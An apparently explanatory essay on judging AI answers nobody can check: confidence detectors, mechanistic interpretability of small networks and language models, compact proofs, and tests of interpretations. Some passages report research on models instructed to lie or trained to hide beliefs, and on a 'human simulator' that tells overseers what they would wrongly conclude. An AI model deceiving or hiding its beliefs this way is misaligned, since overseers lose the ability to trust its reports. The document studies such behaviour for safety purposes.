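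An invented example shows how this can make a detector that reads only confidence unreliable. On 1,000 checked questions, a model gives 900 right answers, 810 of them confidently, and 100 wrong ones, 20 of them confidently. The detector accepts the 830 confident answers, and 98% of them are right. On 1,000 harder questions, the model gives 500 right answers, 450 of them confidently, and 500 wrong ones, 400 of them confidently, because it has learned a misconception that is common in its training data. The detector accepts 850 answers, and 53% of them are right. People who can't check the answers to the harder questions won't notice this drop in accuracy.

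The hardest signal to separate from truth is what people would say. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites a distinction that Paul Christiano and colleagues drew in 2021. A "direct translator" reports what the model's internal state represents as true, while a "human simulator" reports what a person with limited evidence would conclude. If people mark the training answers, the two get the same marks on every question that people can judge correctly. Where people are mistaken, the simulator gets better marks, although those are the questions on which the translator would be useful.

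Research on lying tests part of this directly, because a model that lies says something other than what it represents as true. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 31 models instructed to lie and found that detection was better on more capable models. The detectors that read activations or output probabilities did much worse on 13 models trained to hide particular beliefs. A detector that read the reasoning traces still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but this was partly because Cooney had used the traces to confirm what those models believed. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high confidence about a model's beliefs. Even a perfect lie detector would not catch a sincere mistake, such as a model's belief that Obama was born in Chicago.

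## Can a mechanism be understood well enough to vouch for unchecked answers?

People trust a pocket calculator's answer to 48,215 + 77,906, which hardly anyone has checked, because calculators have been right so often. An engineer who knows the circuit has a further reason, because it adds digit by digit and carries, which works for every pair of numbers that fits on the display. Researchers now understand a few neural networks almost this well. These networks are tiny and do sums that anyone could check, so nobody needs this kind of reason to trust them. But they are the best cases available, and they make it easier to see what conclusions an understanding of a mechanism can support.

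### A network that adds by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer network to do modular addition, which is like adding on a clock with 113 hours. On this clock, 70 + 60 is 17, because 130 goes past 113 by 17. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It first memorised these and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%.

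The researchers then worked out its method, which is to turn numbers into angles and add the angles. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113, so that the number a corresponds to the angle wa. To add a and b, the network does the following for a few values of k:

1. It looks up the sine and cosine of wa and of wb.
2. It combines them into the cosine and sine of the total angle, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching identity for the sine.
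3. It scores every possible answer c from 0 to 112 by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is equal to cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
4. It adds up each answer's scores for the different values of k and picks the answer with the highest total.

A cosine is at most 1, and it equals 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Since 113 is prime, this happens only when c is the right answer.

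The network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 70 + 60 with k = 14, each unit is 14/113 of a turn. With full turns dropped, 70 comes to 76/113 of a turn, 60 comes to 49/113, and their sum comes to 12/113. The answer 17 also comes to 12/113, so it scores 1. But 25 comes to 11/113, which is almost the same direction, and scores 0.998. Telling them apart requires the other values of k. If all five count equally, 17 gets a total of 5 and 25 gets about 1.4.

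Nobody has to repeat this for the other 12,768 sums, because the score of a wrong answer depends only on how far it is from the right one. There are just 112 possible distances, and checking them all shows that no wrong answer scores more than 2.6. An exact version of this method would therefore get every sum right, including sums nobody has tried.

The trained network only approximates the method. Scores of this form account for 95% of the variation in the network's own scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from its output made the network perform worse, while removing everything else reduced its error by 70%. This is very good evidence that the network adds by rotation, but the unexplained part could still make it get a few sums wrong. The researchers could check this by running the network on all 12,769 sums.

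The network's training also provides an example of two methods with the same track record. Early on, it had memorised the training sums and got all of them right, just as it did later when it added by rotation. An observer could have told the two methods apart by reading the weights, but not by checking the answers to those sums. The observer would still have needed to be careful, because the rotation circuit formed well before accuracy on new sums jumped. Until then, the memorised answers still interfered, so the circuit did not yet control the output.

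An explanation of one network may not fit another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing the training settings led networks to learn qualitatively different mechanisms for the same sums.

### From an explanation to a proved bound

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned an explanation of this kind into a mathematical guarantee. They trained 151 small networks to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

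These networks work by attending to numbers and copying what they attend to. Attention increases about 3.4-fold each time a number's value goes up by one, so a network given 12, 50, 47, 7 attends to 50 about 40 times as much as to 47. The copying is unreliable only for numbers below about seven, and all four numbers are that small in only about one sequence in 8,000.

The simplest way to prove such a network's accuracy is to run it on all 16.8 million possible sequences. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but a language model has far too many possible inputs for this to work. A shorter proof can use the mechanism. The network's output is built from a weighted average of what it copies from each position. Gross and colleagues use this to prove that the network will get 12, 50, 47, 7 right if it is right on all the simpler sequences made from the largest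 number (50), the last number (7) and at most one of the others. There are far fewer of these simpler sequences to check.

Even shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simple approximations based on the explanation, and assume that whatever the explanation leaves out reduces accuracy as much as it could. The table shows how much computation some of the proofs require and what accuracy they guarantee, averaged over the 151 networks.

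| Proof | Operations needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about some parts | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but with a cruder way of adding up the parts | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Also approximate one minor part crudely | 2 million | 0.0003% |

Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, but shortening a proof weakened the guarantee less when the explanation was better. Among proofs that approximated the attention mechanism by a single pattern, the guarantee was tighter for networks whose attention was close to that pattern.

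The researchers prove that their calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network with this design, so a wrong explanation can make the guarantee weak but not false. A user therefore doesn't have to trust the people who interpreted the network, just as she doesn't have to trust the model that wrote a proof if Lean accepts it.

But the guarantee is an average over all sequences. If all someone knows about a network is the 95.3% guarantee, the network could be wrong on almost 800,000 sequences, and those could all be of the kind she cares about.

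Two groups have extended the method. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) examines the step that Nanda and colleagues had left unexplained, in which the network's middle layer combines the sines and cosines. The researchers studied networks that add on a 59-hour clock by a variant of the rotation method. Each neuron in effect computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and the sum of the areas approximates an integral with the value the network needs. The actual error of this approximation was 3% to 5%, but without trying every input, the researchers could prove only that it was below 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. That is enough to show that the explanation has some content, but the network worked much better than they could prove.

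Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied 100 networks that work out the result of shuffling five objects in one given way and then another. They used their explanation of how the networks work to build a proof of accuracy, which took a third as long as trying every pair of shuffles. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and close to 0% for most of the rest. They found that many of the networks with weak guarantees did depart from their explanation. A proof they tried to build on other researchers' published explanation of such networks guaranteed 0% every time. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly treats compact proofs as a test that researchers can apply to any explanation of a mechanism, however they arrived at it.

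A failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one. All 100 networks were in fact almost perfect, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their proof from the rival explanation may have been too pessimistic.

### Estimating instead of proving

The biggest obstacle to longer-range use of these proofs is that they assume the worst case for everything unexplained. Suppose 100 small errors each push a score up or down by one point at random. Together they will typically shift it by about 10 points, but a proof that includes no information about how they combine must allow for 100. Gross and colleagues found that such allowances could grow until a proof guaranteed nothing. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why a neural network's errors don't accumulate.

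One response is to settle for a good estimate. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded Gross and colleagues' project, has pursued this idea. In 2022 Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out its basis in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. They proposed treating quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason to think they are related, then revising the estimate.

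A single neuron shows how this can save work. Many neurons output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If such a neuron's input is the sum of many unrelated quantities, it will follow a bell curve. Suppose this curve has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. We can then calculate the neuron's average output without running the network: it is 2/√(2π), or about 0.80. Estimating it by sampling would take about 21,000 random inputs for a typical error of 1%, and a hundred times as many for 0.1%. The calculated average and spread can then be used in the calculation for the next layer, and so on to the output.

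*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) develops estimates from structure for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks made of successive layers of neurons, when each layer has many neurons and the weights are random. It is still unknown whether estimates from structure can match sampling in very deep networks, or in narrow ones when the permitted error is tiny. The broader conjecture that some estimate from structure can match any other way of estimating an average is also unresolved.

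Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure, which makes estimates based on the presumption of independence wrong. The paper suggests that finding this structure would probably require access to how the network changed during training. The method also assumes that inputs follow a known distribution, such as a bell curve, but a hospital has only data from actual patients.

If researchers overcome these obstacles, the method could be most valuable for detecting rare failures. A thousand random tests have only a 0.1% chance of catching a failure that happens once in a million inputs. An estimate based on the network's structure might reveal such a failure if it accounted for the mechanism that causes it. At present, though, the method applies to untrained networks, whose answers aren't useful.

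### Sums and symptoms in language models

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warns that the gap may widen as models grow. No one has a compact proof for a large language model, but researchers have explained parts of how such models do particular tasks.

One of the most complete explanations is of the mechanism Llama-3.1-8B uses to add numbers, which also works out dates. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that the 28 neurons involved work much like Nanda's network. Groups of these neurons act as dials with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 positions. For 18 + 4, the dial with 10 positions points to 2, which gives the last digit. The dials with 20 and 50 positions point to 2 and 22, and 22 is the only number below 100 that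 fits both.

To test this, the researchers ran the model on "6 + 8 =", copied the part of its activations that held the sum, and inserted it into a question about months. The model then tended to answer "February", which is month 14 if the count continues past December. When they copied the corresponding activations from "six months after August" into a sum, the model tended to answer 14. It sometimes answered 114 instead, and an error of 100 is to be expected from a mechanism whose largest dial has 100 positions. Switching off the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that part of the layer reduced it only to 86%.

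This is a good reason to trust the model on a sum of two numbers under 100 that nobody has given it, because the dials work the same way for every pair. The researchers probably missed some neurons that matter for large numbers, since most of the drop from 95% to 86% came from sums with two large numbers.

For dates, the mechanism supports less trust. The model correctly answered 82% of questions about months up to a year ahead, and it mostly went wrong when the answer ran past December. Even when the activations came from month questions that the model had answered wrongly, 63% of the transplants produced the right sum. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to turn the total into a month. Feucht and colleagues did not study that conversion, so their explanation of the addition leaves out the step that often fails. They also did not study questions that count backwards,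 such as "four months before July", or any other model.

Medical advice is closer to the kind of question for which people want such evidence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic told Claude 3.5 Haiku about a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about, and the model chose visual disturbances. This is a sensible choice because the findings suggest preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can affect eyesight, though the prompt did not mention the disease.

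The researchers made an attribution graph for the answer. In it, features for pregnancy, high blood pressure and the other findings activated features for preeclampsia, which activated features for further signs of the disease, including visual problems. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model instead recommended asking about decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts, another possible cause of the pain. This result is important because suppressing the disease features should have made no difference if the model had only gone straight from "pregnant" and "headache" to "visual disturbances" by word association.

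A doctor who knew all this would have a better reason to accept the recommendation than one who knew only the model's benchmark score. But the graph describes one answer to one prompt, so it does not establish that the model would base its answer on preeclampsia for the next patient with the disease, or that it would avoid doing so if the same symptoms had another cause.

Even rewording a prompt may change which of a model's features are most active. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared the 20 most active features before and after rewording a sentence in ways meant to preserve its meaning. They worked with small models and searched for the most disruptive changes. With transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, about 14 or 15 of the 20 features stayed the same, on average across the layers, when one word was replaced with a synonym. Only 9 or 10 did when another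 model rephrased the whole sentence. Some of this instability comes from the models themselves, since a single synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next word 21% of the time. Whatever its source, the instability is a problem for someone who wants to rely on an explanation in new cases.

Some researchers are trying to guarantee that an explanation holds across a range of inputs. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate limits on how far a model's attention can change when its input varies within set bounds, so that a finding about one input holds for all those near it. Ladner and Althoff calculated how many features in one layer of GPT-2 were certain to survive changes of wording. Even after retraining the network that reads the features, they could guarantee only 2 or 3 of the 20. Such a guarantee would also cover only different descriptions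 of much the same patient, not the doctor's next patient.

### The need for a specification

Better techniques could remove many of these limits, but even researchers who understood every weight in a model couldn't prove that it was accurate without defining what counts as a right answer. Gross and colleagues point out that their method works for any aspect of performance that has a formal specification. "The largest of the four numbers" is a complete specification, and so is "the remainder when a + b is divided by 113". There is no such specification for the disease a patient has, the effect of a new law or the world's political order in 2200.

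A specification of which answers are right can replace a set of checked answers. Nobody has multiplied most pairs of 50-digit numbers, but the definition of multiplication determines the right answer for every pair. Likewise, the definition of addition lets the analysis of the rotation method cover sums that no one has done. Doctors can often check a particular diagnosis by operating or waiting, but they need the model because they can't write down a rule that gives the right diagnosis for every patient.

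One could try to write a specification by building a simulation of the world and counting an answer as right if it agrees with the simulation. This may work well for bridges, because the equations are accurate. A proof would then show that the model agrees with the simulation, and trust in the model's answers would depend on the simulation, as it does for the double pendulum.

Partial specifications are more promising. Even without knowing which diagnosis is right, a hospital can state that it should not depend on the patient's surname, that it should be the same whether the patient's weight is entered in kilograms or pounds, and that the probabilities of all possible diseases should add up to 100%. A proof that a model always meets such conditions would rule out certain errors in every case, including cases nobody thought to test. But a model could meet them all and still be wrong about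 every patient, for instance by giving everyone the same wrong diagnosis.

Without a full specification, inspection can usually show at most that the model follows a method people already have reason to approve. The preeclampsia graph impresses doctors because it matches what they learnt in medical school, and medical schools teach it because of what happened to earlier patients. Inspecting the model can then justify no more confidence in its answers than the method deserves.

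Inspecting a mechanism can still strongly support a particular answer. Suppose a model forecasts a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, and inspection shows it calculates the orbits of the Earth and the Moon as astronomers do. Even if nobody has ever checked one of the model's forecasts, inspection makes the astronomers' record relevant to its answer. If the model had remembered the date from its training data, the forecast would be only as reliable as the text it came from. People can run the eclipse calculation themselves, so inspection would be more useful when a model applies an approved method to more material than any person could get through, such as a million medical records.

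### Methods new to us

As AI systems become more capable, they may more often find methods that nobody has approved because nobody has thought of them. If inspection could show only that familiar methods are reliable, it would be least useful for these new ones.

An unfamiliar method can still be checked when there is a specification of what it should compute. Nanda's network learned to add by rotation, which no one taught it and schools don't teach children. The researchers had to discover the method in the weights, but once they had described it, a few lines of trigonometry were enough to show that it works. They didn't need evidence from past use because they knew what addition is.

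A new method may be hard to recognise, though. Networks can also learn to multiply on a clock with a prime number of hours. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) explains that earlier researchers found a jumble of all possible frequencies in these networks, which suggested a method quite different from rotation and harder to interpret. They saw a jumble because they had analysed the networks with a tool suited to addition. With a tool suited to multiplication, the same networks looked orderly and turned out to convert multiplication into addition.

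The conversion is easiest to follow on a clock with seven hours. There, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number except 0 is a power of 3. The number 4 is the fourth power and 5 is the fifth, so multiplying them gives the ninth power, because 4 + 5 = 9. The powers repeat after six, so the ninth power equals the third, which is 6. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, since 4 × 5 is 20, which is 6 on this clock. Mathematicians have long known this trick, the discrete logarithm.

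So an inspector who can't make sense of a mechanism should not conclude that it is unsound, since she may just be using the wrong tool. But the researchers found the right tool because mathematicians already understood multiplication on clocks. If a mechanism used mathematics that no one had developed yet, an inspector would have nothing to guide her choice of tool.

The difficult case is a new method for answering questions that have no specification. Suppose a model diagnoses a disease years before any symptoms, and an inspector finds that it relies on a ratio of two blood proteins that no doctor has considered. She now knows how the model reaches its answer, but not whether the ratio predicts the disease. Medical theory might explain why it would, and the method's support would then come from that theory. Otherwise, she needs another reason to trust the method.

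The simplicity of a mechanism may be a reason to trust its unchecked answers. A short rule that reproduces thousands of known diagnoses is unlikely to do so by chance, and it will probably hold for more cases of the same kind. In Nanda's network, a rule with five frequencies accounted for nearly 4,000 training sums and was right about the other 9,000. But if the known diagnoses were only doctors' opinions, the rule may also reproduce the doctors' shared mistakes.

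Testing the steps of the method separately would be better. Researchers would have to wait ten years to see whether a healthy patient falls ill, but a laboratory can measure the two proteins in stored blood samples from people who later developed the disease and compare their ratio with that of people who stayed well. No one would have known to do this before the inspection, which turned a prediction that nobody could check yet into a hypothesis that researchers can test within weeks. The inspection is not enough by itself to justify trusting the new method.

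Understanding a mechanism well enough to trust its unchecked answers requires steps that people can test. If a model's forecast for the year 2200 rests on a new theory of how states collapse, historians can compare the theory with states that have collapsed, but they can't test the forecast's assumption that states in 2200 will collapse for the same reasons.

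## How can anyone tell whether an interpretation of internals is true?

When researchers explained how small networks pick the largest of four numbers, a mistake in the explanation would have weakened their guarantee about the networks without making it false. Nobody has such a guarantee for a language model. A doctor who accepts a model's advice because the model seems to have recognised preeclampsia is relying on the explanation itself, which can be clear and medically sensible but wrong about the model.

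### What a true interpretation has to get right

One claim is that Claude adds 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of about 92 with a last digit of 5. If the claim matches the computation, the model's activations contain both numbers and later steps use them. If the claim is complete, nothing else has much influence on the answer. Researchers can also test it by changing the last digit from 5 to 6 inside the model. The answer should then change to 96, the number ending in 6 nearest to 92.

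*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of the theory of deep learning, describes interpreting a model as proposing internal variables, deriving predictions from them, and intervening on the model to see if the predictions hold. By this standard, a probe can suggest an explanation but isn't enough to establish one.

Barez and colleagues propose scoring interpretations on five dimensions, four of which bear on truth. One is whether the importance an interpretation gives each component matches the component's measured effect, and another is how much of the behaviour the interpretation covers. The other two are whether it still holds after changes that shouldn't matter, such as rewording the prompt, and whether the components it names are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour. The fifth dimension is whether people can understand and use the interpretation.

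### Ablation, patching and steering

Researchers can ablate a component, or switch it off, by replacing its activations with zeros or with their average over many texts. The share of performance the model loses measures how necessary the component is. For instance, switching off Llama-3.1-8B's 28 addition neurons reduced its accuracy on sums by about three quarters. Researchers can also switch off everything except a circuit to test whether the circuit is sufficient.

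Ablation doesn't show what a component does. A car stops in much the same way whether someone removes its battery or its fuel pump. The result also depends on which values replace the component's activations. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that one automatic method, searching GPT-2 with the same threshold, found circuits with about 350 connections on average when it filled in activations from an altered sentence, and about 2,200 when it filled in zeros.

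Activation patching is more specific. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three runs of the model. In the first, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and favours "Mary". In the second it reads the same sentence with Mary giving the drink, and favours "John". In the third it reads the second sentence again, but the researchers copy one component's activations from the first run and let the rest of the computation proceed. The result is

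(patched score − second score) / (first score − second score).

Suppose the score is the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", and it is 4 in the first run, −4 in the second and 2 in the third. The patch restored 6 of a possible 8 points, or 75%. This is good evidence that the component carries information about who gave the drink. The test doesn't measure processing that is the same for both sentences, such as the mechanism that makes the model answer with a name at all.

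Steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations while it writes. To make a model give way to users less often, researchers might average its activations on texts in which someone stands firm, subtract the average on texts in which someone gives way, and add the difference. If the model then stands firm, the direction can influence its behaviour, but the model may not use that direction when it stands firm without steering. Barez and colleagues also report that steering directions often work less well on related tasks, which suggests that they partly capture superficial features of the texts they came from.

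### Different circuits for the same task

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations can pass such tests. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in more than one way, for example by computing "at least one, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

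The researchers checked every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logical operation such as AND or OR. On average, a circuit had about 536 consistent readings, for more than 45,000 explanations in all. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network didn't narrow the explanations to one either. They tried two algorithms, and the network matched both perfectly, in 159 ways.

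XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation of how a network computes it has very few facts to fit. The number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several operations at once, but it rose with network size, from a median of 38 circuit interpretations with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five.

Chen and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, on the task of naming who received the drink. Their search method penalised each new circuit for reusing connections from earlier ones. It produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both ranked the right name higher every time. The two shared only 96 connections, about as many as expected by chance. After 20 searches, 7,382 connections had appeared in at least one circuit and only 11 in all of them. Chen and colleagues conclude that each circuit is one of many valid ways to do the task, and that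 researchers should stop calling any of them *the* mechanism.

Two of their own results make the circuits look less independent than this suggests. The 11 shared connections, running alone, still preferred the right name more than 90% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. And when the researchers removed the first circuit and ran everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, although everything else included more than nine tenths of the second circuit. Either the 96 shared connections are vital, or the second circuit does the task only when the rest of the model is silent. (Chen and colleagues did find good circuits that avoided the three most important connections, but only after splitting the task in two according to the order of the names.)

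Makou and colleagues address the worry about non-uniqueness more directly. They gave five models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a task that only requires copying. After a sequence like "A B C D … A B C", the model should write D. They grouped the words into bands by how common they were and extracted 75 circuits. Circuits from different bands looked different, but the differences didn't seem to reflect separate mechanisms for common and rare words. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one band also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

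To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The same tests did find two mechanisms in these models. The method can still miss very small differences, and it doesn't cover what happens inside components. They recommend running every circuit under every condition before calling two circuits different mechanisms, and keeping only the connections found in most of several searches.

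Some philosophers doubt that there should be a single correct interpretation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the real one. They would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Méloux and colleagues see a similar pragmatic view as one way to resolve the problem they raise.

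Someone deciding whether to trust a model's answer needs to choose between rival explanations only if they imply different reliability on her kind of question. The two ways of computing XOR give the same output for every input, so she doesn't need to know which one a network uses. A method based on how a disease works and a shortcut based on medical wording can also fit the same experiments, but they give different answers for unusual patients. An inspector should therefore focus on experiments that would distinguish those two, even if she can't rule out thousands of harmless alternatives.

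### Comparing with a random network

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a classifier. They replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers. Some kinds of map hardly changed, so they couldn't have been showing what the classifier had learnt.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this check to sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which may be active at once. Because there are tens of thousands of features, researchers usually have a language model describe each one from passages that activate it. The model then uses the description to judge whether someone has marked the right words in other passages. The feature gets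 a high score if the model judges well.

Heap and colleagues computed these scores for models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and for copies with random weights. The scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped in the largest model, but the randomised copies scored lower in the smallest models.

The scores are right in a sense, because a random network's activations still depend on which word it is reading. An autoencoder can find a feature that is active only on the word "river", and "the word river" describes it correctly, but the feature isn't something the network learnt. Heap and colleagues found that trained and random networks do differ in how widely a feature's activity is spread over different words. In trained models, features in deeper layers were active on a wider range of words, as one would expect of abstract ideas, while in random ones they remained active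 on only one word or a few.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. On a test of whether editing features changes the model's output in the intended way, they scored 0.73 and normal ones scored 0.72. One kind of randomised autoencoder still had a good deal of room to learn, though, because its directions could move up to about 37 degrees from where they started.

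The same researchers also built artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, four types of autoencoder accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of the types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. This result is more worrying than the comparison with random parts, because the correct features were known and the usual measure of success, the share of variation accounted for, barely reflected that most of them were missing.

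Comparing a circuit with random alternatives can also support an interpretation. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. A circuit of six of its 16 attention heads (the units that carry information between positions) had an AUROC of 0.953. In a sample of 200 random sets of six heads, the average was 0.869 and only eight did as well as the circuit. The circuit is therefore much better than a typical set, but if the sample is representative, about 320 of the 8,008 possible sets would match it.

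Researchers check probes in a similar way, by training a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy from the first one's. If the first probe identifies a disease 90% of the time and the second reproduces its meaningless labels 85% of the time, most of the 90% shows only that the probe can memorise labels. Barez and colleagues also cite a finding by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently complicated translation of its internals can make even a random network appear to follow a given algorithm. An interpretation is therefore more convincing if it needs only a simple translation.

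### When an intervention works through another pathway

Méloux and colleagues cite a 2023 warning by Makelov and colleagues that patching can activate a dormant pathway that plays no part in the model's normal operation.

Suppose one of a model's activations is 1 for a sentence about France and −1 for a sentence about Spain, but no later step reads it. A second activation can make the model write "Paris", but it is 0 for both sentences. The pair of activations is therefore (1, 0) for France and (−1, 0) for Spain. A researcher looking for a direction that controls the answer tries the diagonal between the two activations. Patching the Spain sentence to match the France sentence along the diagonal adds 1 to both numbers, which gives (0, 1). The second activation is now on, so the model writes "Paris", and the researcher concludes that the model stores the country along the diagonal. But without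 the patch, only the first activation differs between the sentences, and it has no effect on what the model writes.

In this example, patching each activation separately would expose the mistake. Copying either one alone changes nothing, because no later step uses the first, and the second is 0 in both sentences.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues responded to criticism of their method in 2024, arguing that its explanations still let people predict and manipulate what a model does. That is a fair defence if the aim is to control the model, but it doesn't help the doctor, who wants to know how the model reached its answer without interference.

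A stricter test, causal scrubbing, uses only activations that the model itself produces. An interpretation implies that some inputs are interchangeable at a given point in the model. For example, if a component carries only the last digit of a sum, its activations for 36 + 59 and 21 + 44 should be interchangeable, since both totals end in 5. Researchers swap them and check whether the model's answers stay the same. If the component also carried the size of the total, the swap would change the answer.

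### Backup components

When researchers disable the attention heads that GPT-2 normally uses to copy names, other heads that had been mostly inactive take over. Kevin Wang and colleagues described these backup heads in 2022. A year later, McGrath and colleagues found that a model could compensate in this way for the loss of a whole layer, and called it the hydra effect.

Ablation understates a component's importance when a backup compensates for its loss. If a component adds 3 to the right answer's score, and a backup adds 2 once the component is removed, ablation lowers the score by only 1, so the component seems a third as important as it is. Chen and colleagues report an extreme case in GPT-2. Removing any one of three connections left its accuracy on the name task at 99.8% or higher, so each would have seemed unimportant if tested alone, but removing any two reduced accuracy to about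 31%.

The obvious remedy is to remove components in combination, but there are too many combinations to test easily. By Chen and colleagues' count, GPT-2 has about 32,500 connections, which form more than 500 million pairs, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. Calculating how much a component adds directly to the score of each possible answer takes less computation and triggers no backup, because nothing is removed. However, this misses whatever the component contributes through later components. Running a circuit alone is another useful check, because backups outside the circuit can't then make up for its weaknesses.

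### What replacement models leave out

Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variance in a behaviour. If a sound circuit explains 80% of the variance in how strongly a model favours the right diagnosis, the other 20% may be harmless noise spread over all patients, or it may come from a shortcut that doesn't affect the answer for most patients but decides it for a few.

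A circuit can also look more complete than it is. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, instead of only the connections the search selected. Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Attribution graphs have a further gap because they describe a replacement model. Researchers often judge the replacement by how much of the original model's performance it preserves. Suppose the original has a prediction error of 2.0, which rises to 10 with one layer switched off and to 2.4 with the replacement in that layer's place. The replacement has then recovered 95% of the lost performance. But two networks can produce the same output by different algorithms, and Barez and colleagues warn that a replacement may contain features and circuits that the original lacks. It may also miss some of the original's.

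Researchers can check whether a circuit exists only in the replacement model by testing it in the original. Anthropic's researchers did this when they suppressed the preeclampsia features in Claude itself, and the recommendation changed as the graph implied. Barez and colleagues suggest doing this systematically, by making matching changes in both models and comparing the results, or by training replacements to pass this test.

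Showing that nothing outside the graph matters is harder. Queloz and Beckmann require that sound circuitry control the output, so anyone relying on their account also needs to know what happens outside the graph. For a single answer, researchers can replace the activity outside the circuit with activity from other prompts. If the model still gives the same answer, the circuit was at least enough to produce it.

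### Is this output checking again?

Nearly all these tests end with a researcher looking at the model's output. Williams and colleagues stress that researchers learn what a component does by interfering with it and watching the model's behaviour, and they call the usual contrast between mechanistic and behavioural methods misleading at best. This seems to threaten the whole idea of process evidence, because it was supposed to help where nobody can check the outputs, yet researchers use outputs to confirm it.

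An interpretation of a model's internals predicts the model's output, so a researcher can test it by reading that output, even if she doesn't know whether the output is true. She does need to know the right answers to build a track record of the model's accuracy.

Some of the best evidence for an interpretation comes from wrong answers. When researchers copied the sum of 6 and 8 into Llama's processing of a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February". This supported their interpretation because it was no longer the right answer to the question as written.

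An interpretation can be tested even on questions that nobody can answer. Suppose a model forecasts that an alliance will still exist in 2200, and an inspector thinks the forecast depends on the model's estimate of the members' populations. She lowers the estimate inside the model and predicts that it will now forecast a break-up. She can check within the hour whether the forecast changes as she predicted.

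Researchers do rely on known answers when they name features. To call a feature "preeclampsia", they have to recognise which texts are about preeclampsia. This requires them to know what the texts mean, but not which patients had the disease or whether the model's advice to those patients was right.

So the circularity objection fails, as long as the interpretation is only meant to establish which process the model used. The claim that this process is a good guide to alliances in 2200 is a separate premise, which patching cannot support.

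### From ordinary questions to hard ones

In principle, researchers can test an interpretation on questions that nobody can answer. Suppose they draw 200 such questions at random, use the interpretation to predict the result of one change inside the model for each, and are right every time. They can then be 95% confident that such predictions fail on fewer than 1.5% of questions of this kind. A track record of the model's answers couldn't provide this evidence, because nobody could check whether the 200 answers were correct.

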